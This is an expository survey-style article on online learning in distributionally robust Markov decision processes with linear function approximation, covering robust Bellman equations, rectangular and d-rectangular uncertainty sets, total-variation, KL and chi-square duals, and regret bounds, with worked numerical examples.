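# Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation: Regret and Suboptimality Bounds in Online Learning

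## What is a distributionally robust decision process, and what does an online learner try to achieve in one?

A distributionally robust Markov decision process is a model of sequential decisions in which the probabilities of moving from one situation to the next may lie anywhere in a given set, and the aim is to find a policy that does well under the worst of them. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of learning to make good decisions by trial and error, use it when they train a policy in one environment but need it to work in another. In the online version with linear function approximation, the learner gathers its own data in the training environment and uses a modest number of features to represent a state space too large to list. The central theorems bound how far the learner's policies fall short of the best robust policy after a given number of episodes.

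### States, actions and values

An episodic Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. At step h, the agent observes the state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1. The next state is then drawn from a distribution P_h(· | s, a), which depends only on the step and the current state and action. The transition kernel P is the collection of these distributions for every step, state and action. A policy π specifies an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state and step.

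The value function of a policy is the expected reward still to come:

V_h^{π,P}(s) = E[ r_h(s_h, a_h) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) | s_h = s ],

where the expectation runs over the trajectories that π produces under P. The Q-function Q_h^{π,P}(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that takes action a at step h and follows π only from step h + 1 onwards. Both lie between 0 and H, and the Bellman equation ties them together:

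Q_h^{π,P}(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[ V_{h+1}^{π,P}(s′) ], with s′ drawn from P_h(· | s, a).

Anyone who knows P can therefore find the best policy by working backwards from the last step and choosing the action with the largest Q-value at each state. The calculation must include the value of the next state because an action with a good immediate reward may lead to a state from which little reward can follow (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

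### A worst case around the training environment

How well a policy computed this way performs depends on how accurate the kernel is. The kernel often comes from a simulator, while the policy is used in a different environment, a problem usually called the sim-to-real gap. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) gives the examples of infectious disease control, where simulators miss much of how the environment evolves, and of robots that fail a task because the terrain differs slightly from the terrain they trained on. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) works through a case from inventory control, where real demand may differ from historical demand.

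The robust model takes the transition probabilities of the training environment, the nominal kernel P⁰, and surrounds them with an uncertainty set U^ρ(P⁰) of other kernels. The radius ρ is the uncertainty level. Most of the results below measure distance by total variation (TV), the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, so that ρ = 0.2 lets the chance of any event at a single transition move by at most 0.2. The robust value function of a policy is its value under the worst kernel in the set:

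V_h^{π,ρ}(s) = inf { V_h^{π,P}(s) : P in U^ρ(P⁰) }.

The optimal robust policy makes this worst case as good as possible. When ρ = 0, only the nominal kernel remains, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Rewards stay fixed. A fuller model could let them vary too, but Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, leave this out because the transitions cause the main technical difficulty.

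The best action in the training environment can differ from the robust choice. Consider an agent with two actions at the first of two steps. It can gamble, which gives no immediate reward but leads with probability 0.9 to a good state worth 1 at the second step, and otherwise to a bad state worth 0. Or it can take a reward of 0.8 immediately and end in the bad state for certain. The gamble is better in the training environment, where its expected reward is 0.9. With ρ = 0.2, an adversary can lower the probability of the good state to 0.7 but cannot reduce the immediate reward, so the robust choice is to take the 0.8. The two actions are equally good at ρ = 0.1, and the immediate reward is better when ρ is larger.

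How ρ is chosen depends on what the uncertainty set is for. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013) mentions sets built from statistical confidence intervals, which describe the error in estimating a single true kernel. Such a set shrinks as data accumulate. In the sim-to-real setting, the set stays the same size even if the training environment is known perfectly, because training data don't show how much the deployment environment differs from it. The theory takes ρ as an input and offers no way to learn it.

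Liu and Xu trace the model to Satia and Lave in 1973 and to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The 2005 papers made the model computable. Chen and colleagues credit them with the robust Bellman operator, a one-step backup that replaces the expected value of the next state with its worst case. They also credit the two papers with proving that a single deterministic policy attains the best robust value from every starting state. Both results require an uncertainty set that lets the adversary choose transition probabilities separately for each state and action.

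### What the online learner may do

How hard it is to learn the robust policy depends on how the learner gets its data. Much of the earlier theory assumes the learner has a generative model, which returns a sample of the next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Other work assumes a fixed dataset collected in advance. In online learning, the learner has neither and instead plays K episodes in the training environment. At the start of episode k, it sees an initial state s_1^k and commits to a policy π^k, which it follows for H steps under the nominal kernel. It can then use everything it has observed so far to choose π^{k+1}. A "simulator" in the everyday sense, a program that imitates the world and runs forward from its starting point, counts as a training environment here, and the learner can't start it from an arbitrary state.

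Liu and Xu argue for this protocol because the alternatives require things people seldom have. An accurate generative model is usually unavailable. Guarantees for fixed datasets typically require the data to cover whatever the optimal policy would encounter under every kernel in the uncertainty set, and nobody can check that condition without already knowing the optimal policy. An online learner, however, must reach informative states through its own actions. The robust problem adds the concern, central to Lu and colleagues' paper, that some states that matter after deployment may hardly ever occur in training.

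Liu and Xu measure success by average suboptimality,

AveSubopt(K) = (1/K) Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V_1^{⋆,ρ}(s_1^k) − V_1^{π^k,ρ}(s_1^k) ],

where V^{⋆,ρ} is the best robust value that any policy attains. Robust regret is K times this, the form that *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) uses. That paper describes the objective as controlling the risk of worst-case outcomes during learning, which could mislead. The training episodes run under the nominal kernel, and the reward the agent collects in them appears nowhere in the formula. Each policy is charged for what it would lose, compared with the best robust policy, if someone deployed it and the worst kernel came true.

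In the two-step example with ρ = 0.2, an agent that gambles in each of 100 episodes earns about 90 in training and has a robust regret of 100 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 10. An agent that always takes the sure payment earns 80 and has a robust regret of zero. The gambling agent has the lower ordinary regret, which compares values under the nominal kernel. A small robust regret therefore guarantees neither high reward nor safe behaviour during training. The learner also cannot measure its robust regret directly from the returns it observes, because they average out to the nominal value of its policies, so it has to infer the worst case from what it has learned about P⁰.

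A bound on the average shortfall also yields one good policy to deploy. Chen and colleagues explain how to get it in the ordinary problem, by picking one of the K policies uniformly at random. From a fixed starting state, this policy's expected shortfall equals the average over the episodes, and Markov's inequality limits how often the shortfall can be much larger. The argument only requires that no shortfall is negative, so it also applies to robust values. If the expected average shortfall is 0.01, the randomly chosen policy is within 0.1 of the best with probability at least 90%. If regret grows like C√K, the average shortfall is C/√K, so it takes about C²/ε² episodes to reduce it to ε.

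### Why the number of states has to disappear from the bound

For an ordinary process with S states and A actions, no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(H³SAK) once K is at least of order SAH. Chen and colleagues prove this with a process built from S/2 separate two-state problems, and each episode starts in one of them. In each problem, one state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other gives no reward and cannot be left. At each step, one action is very slightly less likely than the rest to move the agent from the first state to the second. The bound grows with S because what the agent learns in one problem does not help it in the others, so it must learn the best actions separately in each.

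Suppose a machine with 20 on–off sensors has 2²⁰ states (about a million), four actions and a horizon of 10, and we want an average gap of 1 out of a possible 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound translates into H³SA/ε² episodes, or about four billion, and each additional sensor doubles that number. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that in such problems, a set of learning episodes never reaches most states. A learner can therefore do better only if the problem has structure that lets it use information from one state in another.

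Features supply it. A feature map φ assigns to each state and action a vector of d known numbers, and linear function approximation looks for Q-functions of the form ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩, a weighted sum of the features with d unknown weights. An arbitrary process need not have Q-functions of this form. The linear Markov decision process is an assumption under which it does. It requires that

P_h(· | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(·)⟩ and r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩,

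where μ_h is a list of d unknown measures over next states and θ_h is a vector of d reward weights. Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

Q_h^π(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h + ∫ V_{h+1}^π(s′) dμ_h(s′)⟩,

so the Q-function of every policy is linear in φ, however irregular V_{h+1}^π may be. The ordinary finite process is the special case with one feature for each state–action pair, d = SA.

Work on the robust problem uses a slightly stricter version, in which the features are non-negative and sum to one, and the d measures are probability distributions, called factor distributions. Each transition distribution is then a mixture of the factor distributions, weighted by the features. If φ(s, a) = (0.7, 0.3), and the next state is worth 5 on average under the first factor distribution and 2 under the second, the expected next value is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, regardless of the number of states.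 Taking a worst case can destroy this linearity, but d-rectangular uncertainty sets preserve it by perturbing each factor distribution separately.

### Optimism, and the benchmarks at ρ = 0

The learner still needs a reason to try actions it knows little about, and the standard approach is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner adds a bonus to each estimated value, large enough that with high probability the sum is at least the true value, and then acts as if the sums were correct. The chosen action either turns out to be as good as the sum suggested or yields data that lower the estimate. In the simplest setting, T rounds of choosing among slot machines with unit-variance noise, Chen and colleagues use a bonus of √(2 log(T²/δ)/N) for a machine played N times, where δ controls the probability of error. A machine with 4 plays therefore gets five times the bonus of one with 100. With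 linear features, the bonus depends on how much data the learner has in the direction of φ(s, a), so visits to one state also reduce uncertainty about states with similar features.

Jin and colleagues added this idea to least-squares value iteration, which fits the weights w by regression, and called the resulting algorithm LSVI-UCB. It was the first algorithm for linear Markov decision processes with polynomial running time and sample complexity that did not need a generative model. Both the original paper and its 2020 conference version give a regret of order √(d³H⁴K), which does not depend on S. (They write it as √(d³H³T), where T = HK is the number of steps.) If 20 features were enough for the machine above, the leading term would give 80 million episodes instead of four billion. If the true transitions are only within ζ of a linear model in TV distance, the bound on the average gap gains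 a term of order ζdH² that more data cannot remove. For d = 20 and H = 10, this term is 2000ζ, ignoring constants, which exceeds the largest possible value of 10 unless ζ is below about 0.005.

The bound was too large by a factor of √(dH). He, Zhao and colleagues (2022) removed this factor in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* with LSVI-UCB++, which weights each observation according to the estimated variance of the next value. For large K, its regret is of order d√(H³K), which matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound that Zhou and colleagues proved in 2021. In the running example, the leading term drops to 400,000 episodes. The two rates, √(d³H⁴K) and d√(H³K), are the benchmarks for every robust bound that follows.

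The second is still the worst-case benchmark in 2026, and research on the ordinary problem has moved to finer questions. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study processes in which every suboptimal action is worse than the best one by at least some Δ. They show that the expected regret of LSVI-UCB++ is then of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵ up to logarithms, which grows far more slowly than √K. They also prove that every algorithm must incur at least dH³ log K/Δ, so a factor of d in the leading term remains open. Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*, let an adversary change the losses from episode to episode and obtain the first polynomial-time algorithm with regret proportional to √K, where earlier efficient methods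 had reached only K^{3/4}. Their adversary acts during training and does not change the transitions. In the robust problem, training is stationary and an adversary picks the transitions only during evaluation.

### Early linear approximation for robust processes

Attempts to combine the robust model with linear features predate these benchmarks. In a 2014 conference paper, Tamar and colleagues presented what they described as the first attempt to scale up robust processes. They took the uncertainty set as known, approximated the robust value function by a weighted sum of features, and fitted the weights from a long sampled trajectory. Their estimates converge as the numbers of samples and iterations both go to infinity, provided that γP(s′ | s, π(s)) ≤ βP̂(s′ | s, π(s)) for some β < 1 and every kernel P in the set. Here P̂ is the kernel that generates the data and γ < 1 is a discount factor,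 which shrinks later rewards in a process without a fixed horizon. With γ = 0.95, the condition requires that no transition be more than about 5% likelier under any kernel in the set than under P̂. Tamar and colleagues call the condition restrictive, but it exempts transitions into terminal states, so it suits their application, pricing options that the holder can exercise early. They also show that the iteration may diverge if the condition fails at even one state.

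Badrinath and Kalathil followed in 2021 with an online algorithm that learns robust values by linear projection, again with an asymptotic guarantee. According to Lu and colleagues, the algorithm assumes access to policies that already explore well, so it does not address exploration. An asymptotic guarantee also does not bound the error after K episodes. Liu and Xu gave the first such bound for online robust learning with linear features in 2024.

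## How is the worst case computed one step at a time?

A robust value is an infimum over whole kernels. With 10 steps, 100 states and 4 actions, an adversary looking for the worst kernel must choose 4,000 distributions together. Backward induction replaces this joint search with 4,000 small ones, but this is correct only if the adversary can make each choice without restricting the others.

### The robust Bellman equations

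Let U_h(s, a) be the set of next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows at step h after action a in state s. The robust Bellman operator takes a function V of the next state and returns

(T_h V)(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + inf { E_{s′∼q}[V(s′)] : q in U_h(s, a) }.

For a fixed policy π, the robust Bellman equations are

Q_h^{π,ρ}(s, a) = (T_h V_{h+1}^{π,ρ})(s, a) and V_h^{π,ρ}(s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) Q_h^{π,ρ}(s, a),

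starting from V_{H+1} = 0. For the optimal policy, a maximum replaces the average over actions:

V_h^{⋆,ρ}(s) = max_a Q_h^{⋆,ρ}(s, a), with Q_h^{⋆,ρ} = T_h V_{h+1}^{⋆,ρ}.

The equation for Q_h^{π,ρ} follows from two bounds. Under any kernel P in the uncertainty set, the policy earns at least its robust value from step h + 1 onwards. Its Q-value at step h is therefore at least r_h(s, a) plus the expectation of V_{h+1}^{π,ρ} under P_h(· | s, a), which is at least (T_h V_{h+1}^{π,ρ})(s, a). Conversely, the adversary can pick a minimising distribution at every step, state and action and combine them into one kernel, under which the Q-value equals (T_h V_{h+1}^{π,ρ})(s, a). This requires the combined kernel to belong to the uncertainty set, which rectangularity guarantees.

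### A coupled adversary breaks the recursion

Suppose an episode begins with a move to state A or state B, each with probability 1/2. The agent then reaches a good state worth 1 with probability p from A and 1 − p from B. Otherwise it ends in a bad state worth 0. The adversary may choose any p between 0.2 and 0.8, but must use the same p at both states.

The value at the start is ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5 whatever the adversary does. Backward induction instead picks the worst p separately at each state. It uses p = 0.2 at A and p = 0.8 at B, which makes each state worth 0.2. Averaging them gives a starting value of 0.2, which no kernel in the set produces. This error can lead the agent to take a sure reward of 0.4 at the start over a route that is worth 0.5 under every kernel.

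The recursion computes the robust value for a larger uncertainty set, the smallest one that contains the original and lets the adversary choose at A and B separately. Enlarging the set cannot raise the worst-case value, so for a fixed policy the result is a valid but pessimistic lower bound on the robust value for the original set.

Grand-Clément collects several other problems that arise without rectangularity. In an example much like this one, where one parameter governs the transitions out of two states, no single policy is optimal both for an agent that starts in one of them and for an agent that starts in either with equal probability. When the adversary's choices are coupled over time, the agent may also need memory. Suppose one of two actions always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, and the agent faces this choice repeatedly without being told which is which. Without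 memory, it can do no better than toss a coin each time, but with memory it needs to toss only once, because the result shows which action to take on every later visit. The episodic model rules this out by letting the adversary choose separately at each step, so a transition at step h reveals nothing about the adversary's choice at step h + 1.

Computation also becomes harder. Grand-Clément gives a proof that even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard for a convex uncertainty set, by encoding the problem of finding a cycle that visits every vertex of a graph once. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, constructs finite-horizon problems whose uncertainty set contains only two kernels and shows that finding the best non-randomised Markov policy, one that depends only on the current step and state, is NP-hard. If the policy is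 allowed to randomise, local search can still fail because the objective has strict local optima that are not global.

The recursion might still be correct under a condition weaker than rectangularity. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires a proof that the recursion gives the true robust value for each pair of policy classes, one for the agent and one for the adversary. Grand-Clément's notes include a theorem for compact convex sets in the discounted problem. The recursion is correct for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors if and only if the adversary can choose separately at each state. However, the theorem allows rewards that depend on the next state. Rewards here have the form r(s, a), and several non-rectangular models keep good properties with such rewards, so the theorem does not exclude every alternative.

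### Separate choices by state, or by state and action

An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product over state–action pairs: the adversary picks a distribution from U_h(s, a) for each pair, and any combination of picks is allowed. It is s-rectangular if it is a product over states only. The adversary then still chooses separately at each state, but its choices for different actions at the same state may constrain one another. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is s-rectangular. For s-rectangular sets, the operator has to minimise the average over actions jointly, so the equations above change to

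V_h^{⋆,ρ}(s) = max_π min_P Σ_a π(a | s) ( r_h(s, a) + E_{s′∼P(·|s,a)}[V_{h+1}^{⋆,ρ}(s′)] ).

Whether the set is s-rectangular or (s,a)-rectangular determines whether the agent can gain by randomising. Suppose that in some state action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, and the adversary picks p from [0, 1]. This set is s-rectangular. Either action on its own is worth 0 in the worst case, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5. If the adversary could choose the two probabilities separately, as under (s,a)-rectangularity, it would set both to 0, and randomising would also be worth 0. In general, under (s,a)-rectangularity, a randomised policy's worst-case value is a weighted average of the actions' separate worst cases. This average can't exceed the largest of them, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

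For s-rectangular sets that are compact and convex, the discounted problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, but this policy may have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the optimal policy chooses the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. The computation is also heavier because each state requires solving a small game between agent and adversary, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular set requires only finding the largest of A numbers.

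Rectangularity makes the worst case less realistic. A floor's friction affects all of a robot's movements at once, yet a rectangular adversary may make the floor slippery in one state and rough in the next. The resulting policy guards against combinations that no actual floor would produce. A d-rectangular set restores some of the link between states, because many states share the same factor distributions.

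### The total variation problem and its dual

There remains the inner problem, the smallest expected next value over one ball of distributions. Let p be the nominal distribution of the next state, and let m be the minimum of V over all states, including those that p never reaches. For a TV ball of radius ρ,

inf { E_q[V] : TV(q, p) ≤ ρ } = max_α { E_p[min(V, α)] − ρ(α − m) },

where the truncation level α runs from the minimum of V to its maximum. The left side is a search over distributions on S states and the right side a search over one number. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the formula from a lemma in Iyengar's 2005 paper.

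One can solve the left side directly. The TV distance between p and q is the amount of probability one has to move to turn p into q. An adversary that can move at most ρ lowers the expected value most by moving probability from the next states with the highest values to the state with the lowest.

The right side follows in two steps. First, capping V at α can only lower it, so E_q[V] ≥ E_q[min(V, α)]. The capped function takes values between m and α, and moving an amount ρ of probability can change its expectation by at most ρ(α − m). Hence, for every q in the ball and every α,

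E_q[V] ≥ E_p[min(V, α)] − ρ(α − m).

Second, some α makes this an equality. Choose α so that values strictly above α have total probability at most ρ, while values of α or more have total probability at least ρ. The adversary removes everything above α, takes the rest of its budget from states worth exactly α, and moves it all to the worst state. The expected value is then

E_p[V; V < α] + α(P(V ≥ α) − ρ) + ρm,

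where the first term counts only states worth less than α. This equals the dual objective at the same α. The best truncation level is therefore the value at which the adversary's budget runs out. Its position also shows up in the slope of the dual objective, P(V > α) − ρ, which is positive as long as more than ρ of the probability lies above α.

The derivation holds even when q gives probability to states that p cannot reach. Earlier work often defined TV distance through the ratio q/p, which is undefined where p is zero, so q was restricted to the states that p reaches. Lu and colleagues drop this restriction and prove that the dual still holds. They write it as the supremum over η of η − E_p[(η − V)_+] − ρ(η − m)_+, which is the same expression because min(V, η) = η − (η − V)_+. With the restriction, m would be the lowest value among the states that p reaches.

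Given a list of states and their values, we can find the worst case by sorting the values and removing probability from the highest-valued states. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives exact algorithms that run in quasi-linear time, meaning linear up to logarithmic factors. The algorithms use the L1 distance, which is twice the TV distance, and cover (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. They also return the worst distribution.

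The remaining obstacle in a large state space is m, a minimum over states that nobody can list. Liu and Xu remove it by assuming a fail state, an absorbing state with zero reward, such as the collapse of a robot. Since rewards are never negative, the fail state has the lowest possible value, so m = 0 and the formula becomes

max over α in [0, H] of { E_p[min(V, α)] − ρα }.

The same assumption later serves as a condition for learning from the training environment alone.

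### One distribution, both ways

Suppose the next state is worth 4 or 2, each with nominal probability 1/2, and ρ = 0.3. There is also a fail state worth 0, which has nominal probability 0. The nominal expected value is 3.

Moving probability directly, the adversary takes 0.3 from the state worth 4 and puts it on the fail state. The expected value falls to

0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.8.

The dual objective is E[min(V, α)] − 0.3α. For α up to 2, the cap α applies to both values, so the objective is α − 0.3α = 0.7α, which reaches 1.4 at α = 2. Between 2 and 4, the cap applies only to the higher value, so the objective is 0.5α + 1 − 0.3α = 1 + 0.2α, which reaches 1.8 at α = 4. Above 4, the cap has no effect, and the objective is 3 − 0.3α, which decreases as α grows. The maximum is therefore 1.8 at α = 4, which matches the direct calculation.

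The truncation level drops when the budget is large enough to remove all the probability on the better state. With ρ = 0.6, the adversary takes all the probability from the state worth 4 and another 0.1 from the state worth 2, which leaves 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The dual also gives 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, at α = 2. The fail state lowers the worst case even though it never occurs in training. If the adversary could use only the two original states, at ρ = 0.3 it would move probability from the better state to the other, and the worst case would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4 instead of 1.8.

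### Kullback–Leibler and chi-square balls

Two other balls are common. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is E_q[log(q/p)], and the chi-square divergence is E_p[(1 − q/p)²]. Both measure how far the ratio q/p strays from 1. For KL balls, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, state the dual as

max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] − λρ },

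and for chi-square balls the dual is

max over α of { E_p[min(V, α)] − √(ρ Var_p(min(V, α))) },

with α again between the minimum and maximum of V. KL penalises the adversary for the logarithm of the ratio, and its worst distribution reweights each next state in proportion to exp(−V/λ), so all the probabilities shift a little towards bad outcomes. The chi-square formula subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation.

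Both divergences are infinite if q gives positive probability to a state where p gives none, so an adversary limited by either one can make known risks more likely but can't introduce a new one. The table shows the effect of each ball, at radius 0.3, on the example above and on a single bad event whose nominal probability is 0.01 or 0.

| Ball | Worst expected value in the example | An event of probability 0.01 can rise to | An event of probability 0 can rise to |
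|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.80 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 2.27 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chi-square | 2.45 | 0.06 | 0 |

Radii are not comparable across the three balls, so the table does not show that TV is always the harshest choice. The last column, however, does not depend on the scale. The KL and chi-square balls cannot lower the example's worst case below 2, the lower of the two values reachable under p, no matter how large their radius is. The TV ball lowers it below 2 as soon as ρ exceeds 0.25. TV therefore suits a designer who worries about failures that the simulator never produces, while KL and chi-square suit one who trusts the simulator's list of outcomes but not their frequencies.

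With a KL ball, the worst-case value reaches its floor at a finite radius. Putting all the probability on one next state s′ gives a divergence of log(1/p(s′)), so once the radius is at least log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive nominal probability, the adversary can always send the agent to the worst next state reachable in training. In the example this happens at log 2, about 0.69. Wang and colleagues prove that the robust problem then reduces to finding the policy whose worst path is best. With a generative model, this takes on the order of SA/p_min samples, up to logarithmic factors, because the learner mainly needs to see each possible next state at least once.

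The shape of the ball affects how many samples learning takes at smaller radii too. According to *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, when a generative model is available, the discounted problem with a TV ball takes no more samples than the ordinary one, and fewer when ρ is larger than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, it takes about one-fiftieth as many, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the same γ and a chi-square ball of radius about 1, the robust problem takes about 100 times as many samples as the ordinary one.

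For linear function approximation, the most important difference between the duals is how they depend on the nominal distribution p. At a fixed α, the TV objective depends on p only through the expectation E_p[min(V, α)], which a learner can estimate by averaging min(V(s′), α) over observed next states or by regressing it on features. The KL dual takes the logarithm of an expectation and the chi-square dual takes the square root of a variance, so both are nonlinear in the expectations that a learner can estimate. Liu and Xu chose TV because this nonlinearity can amplify regression errors.

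## How does d-rectangular structure keep the robust values linear?

In an ordinary linear Markov decision process, Q-functions are linear in the features because an expectation is linear in the distribution. A worst-case expectation over a ball of distributions is generally not linear in the centre of the ball, so robust Q-functions can lose this linearity when ρ > 0, depending on which distributions the balls are centred on.

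### Transitions as mixtures of factors

Liu and Xu use the mixture form of the linear model, with non-negative features that sum to one. At each step h,

P_h⁰(· | s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) μ_{h,i}⁰(·) and r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩.

The learner knows the features and the reward weights θ_h, but not the factor distributions μ_{h,1}⁰, …, μ_{h,d}⁰. In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) justify assuming known rewards by arguing that rewards are easier to learn than transitions.

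The usual linear model also allows negative values in both the features and the measures. Liu and Xu suggest that normalising the features could achieve the extra conditions, but this does not always work with the same d. Suppose there are four state–action pairs and four next states arranged in a ring, and pair j leads to next states j and j + 1 with probability 1/2 each (pair 4 leads to 4 and 1). Then P_4 = P_1 − P_2 + P_3, so three features are enough if negative numbers are allowed. A mixture needs four factors, because a factor with positive weight at pair j can reach only states j and j + 1, so no single factor can supply both the chance of state j at pair j and the chance of state k at another pair k.

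### The uncertainty set and its origin

The d-rectangular set gives each factor its own ball and mixes whatever the adversary picks from the balls:

U_{h,i} = { μ : TV(μ, μ_{h,i}⁰) ≤ ρ },

U_h(s, a) = { Σ_i φ_i(s, a) μ_i : μ_i in U_{h,i} for every i }.

With one feature per state–action pair, each factor is simply the transition distribution of its pair, and the set is (s,a)-rectangular.

The idea comes from operations research. Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, wanted a less pessimistic adversary for medical decisions. A patient's genetics may influence an illness at every stage, so an error in one estimated transition probability tends to come with related errors in others. They wrote every transition distribution as a mixture of r common factors with fixed weights and let the adversary choose the factors. This form alone does not restrict the uncertainty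 set, because with one factor per state–action pair it can represent any set, including those for which evaluating a policy is NP-hard. So they required the adversary to choose each factor from its own set, independently of the others, and called this r-rectangularity.

Under that condition, Goyal and Grand-Clément showed that the adversary's side of the problem is a Markov decision process with r states, one for each factor. From factor i, the adversary draws a next state, the agent's policy selects an action there, and the weights of that state–action pair determine the next factor. The adversary's value function has r entries however many states the agent faces. They also proved that some deterministic policy is optimal and gave a value iteration that finds it. In two numerical examples, their robust policy had a higher reward than a policy computed from an s-rectangular set, both in the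 worst case and under the nominal kernel.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, introduced the d-rectangular set to learning theory by combining it with linear Markov decision processes. For N trajectories collected in advance, they state errors of order √(d/N) if the data cover everything well and √(d³/N) if the data cover only the optimal policy. Liu and Xu (2024), in *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, credit them with the setting but report flaws in the proofs of their main lemmas and theorems. Liu and Xu also say that an assumption about the dual variable of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) problem is ambiguous and possibly too strong to be realistic. The rates are therefore doubtful, but the linearity of the robust Q-function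 does not depend on them.

### Why the infimum splits

Fix a policy π and a step h, and write V for the robust value function V_{h+1}^{π,ρ}. The worst-case expected next value at (s, a) is

inf Σ_i φ_i(s, a) E_{μ_i}[V] = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) · inf { E_{μ_i}[V] : μ_i in U_{h,i} },

where the infimum on the left runs over all choices of μ_1, …, μ_d from their balls. The two sides are equal because each term involves a single factor, the choice of one factor does not restrict the others, and no weight is negative. Let ν_{h,i} be the i-th infimum on the right. With TV balls and a fail state worth 0, the dual formula turns it into

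ν_{h,i} = max over α in [0, H] of { E_{μ_{h,i}⁰}[min(V, α)] − ρα }.

None of these d numbers depends on s or a. Adding the reward gives

Q_h^{π,ρ}(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h + ν_h⟩

at every state except the fail state, where the Q-function is 0. The argument places no condition on the shape of V, so it covers every policy, and it also covers the estimated value functions that a learning algorithm feeds into the backup. The machine with 20 sensors has about four million state–action pairs, but if 20 features describe it, each step requires only 20 one-dimensional maximisations. The fail state makes these easier to compute, but the split does not need it. Without one, the formula for ν_{h,i} contains the lowest value of V, and the Q-function is still linear.

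This argument requires nonnegative features and a separate budget for each factor. If φ_i(s, a) were negative at some pairs, the adversary would make factor i as good as possible there and as bad as possible elsewhere, so no single ν_{h,i} would be the worst case for every pair. If the factors shared one budget, the adversary would put more of it on those with large weights at (s, a), and the division would change from pair to pair.

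Because each ν_{h,i} depends only on V, the same factor distributions are worst at every state and action. The adversary therefore gains nothing from choosing new factors at each state–action pair, as Liu and Xu's definition allows, instead of using the same factors everywhere, as Goyal and Grand-Clément's requires. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding result for the discounted problem. If rewards do not depend on the next state, evaluating a policy over an r-rectangular set gives the same value as evaluating it over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. If rewards do depend on the next state, the worst distribution for a factor may avoid one state at one pair and a different state at another, and the equivalence can fail.

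They conclude that the result severely undermines the case for non-rectangular models, which were meant to link the adversary's choices across states. If a d-rectangular set is less pessimistic than an ordinary ball, the reason must be its shape at each state-action pair.

### A ball around the whole mixture

The more obvious way to make a linear kernel robust is to put a TV ball of radius ρ around each mixture P_h⁰(· | s, a). This ball contains the d-rectangular set, since a mixture cannot move by more than ρ if none of its factors does. Its dual has a single truncation level for the whole mixture:

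max over α of Σ_i φ_i(s, a) { E_{μ_{h,i}⁰}[min(V, α)] − ρα }.

For a fixed α, this is linear in the features. But the best α can change with the features, so the worst case is a maximum of linear functions, which is convex but generally not linear. In the d-rectangular problem, each factor has its own best α, so the value is at least as high as with a single shared α.

A small example shows the difference. Take features (0.3, 0.7), ρ = 0.3 and a fail state worth 0. Factor 1 leads to states worth 4 and 2 with probability 1/2 each. This is the distribution worked through in the previous section, where the worst case was 1.8 at α = 4. Factor 2 leads to states worth 4, 2 and 0 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The adversary takes all of the 0.2 from the best state and another 0.1 from the middle one, which leaves 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, at α = 2. The d-rectangular value is therefore

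0.3 × 1.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.10.

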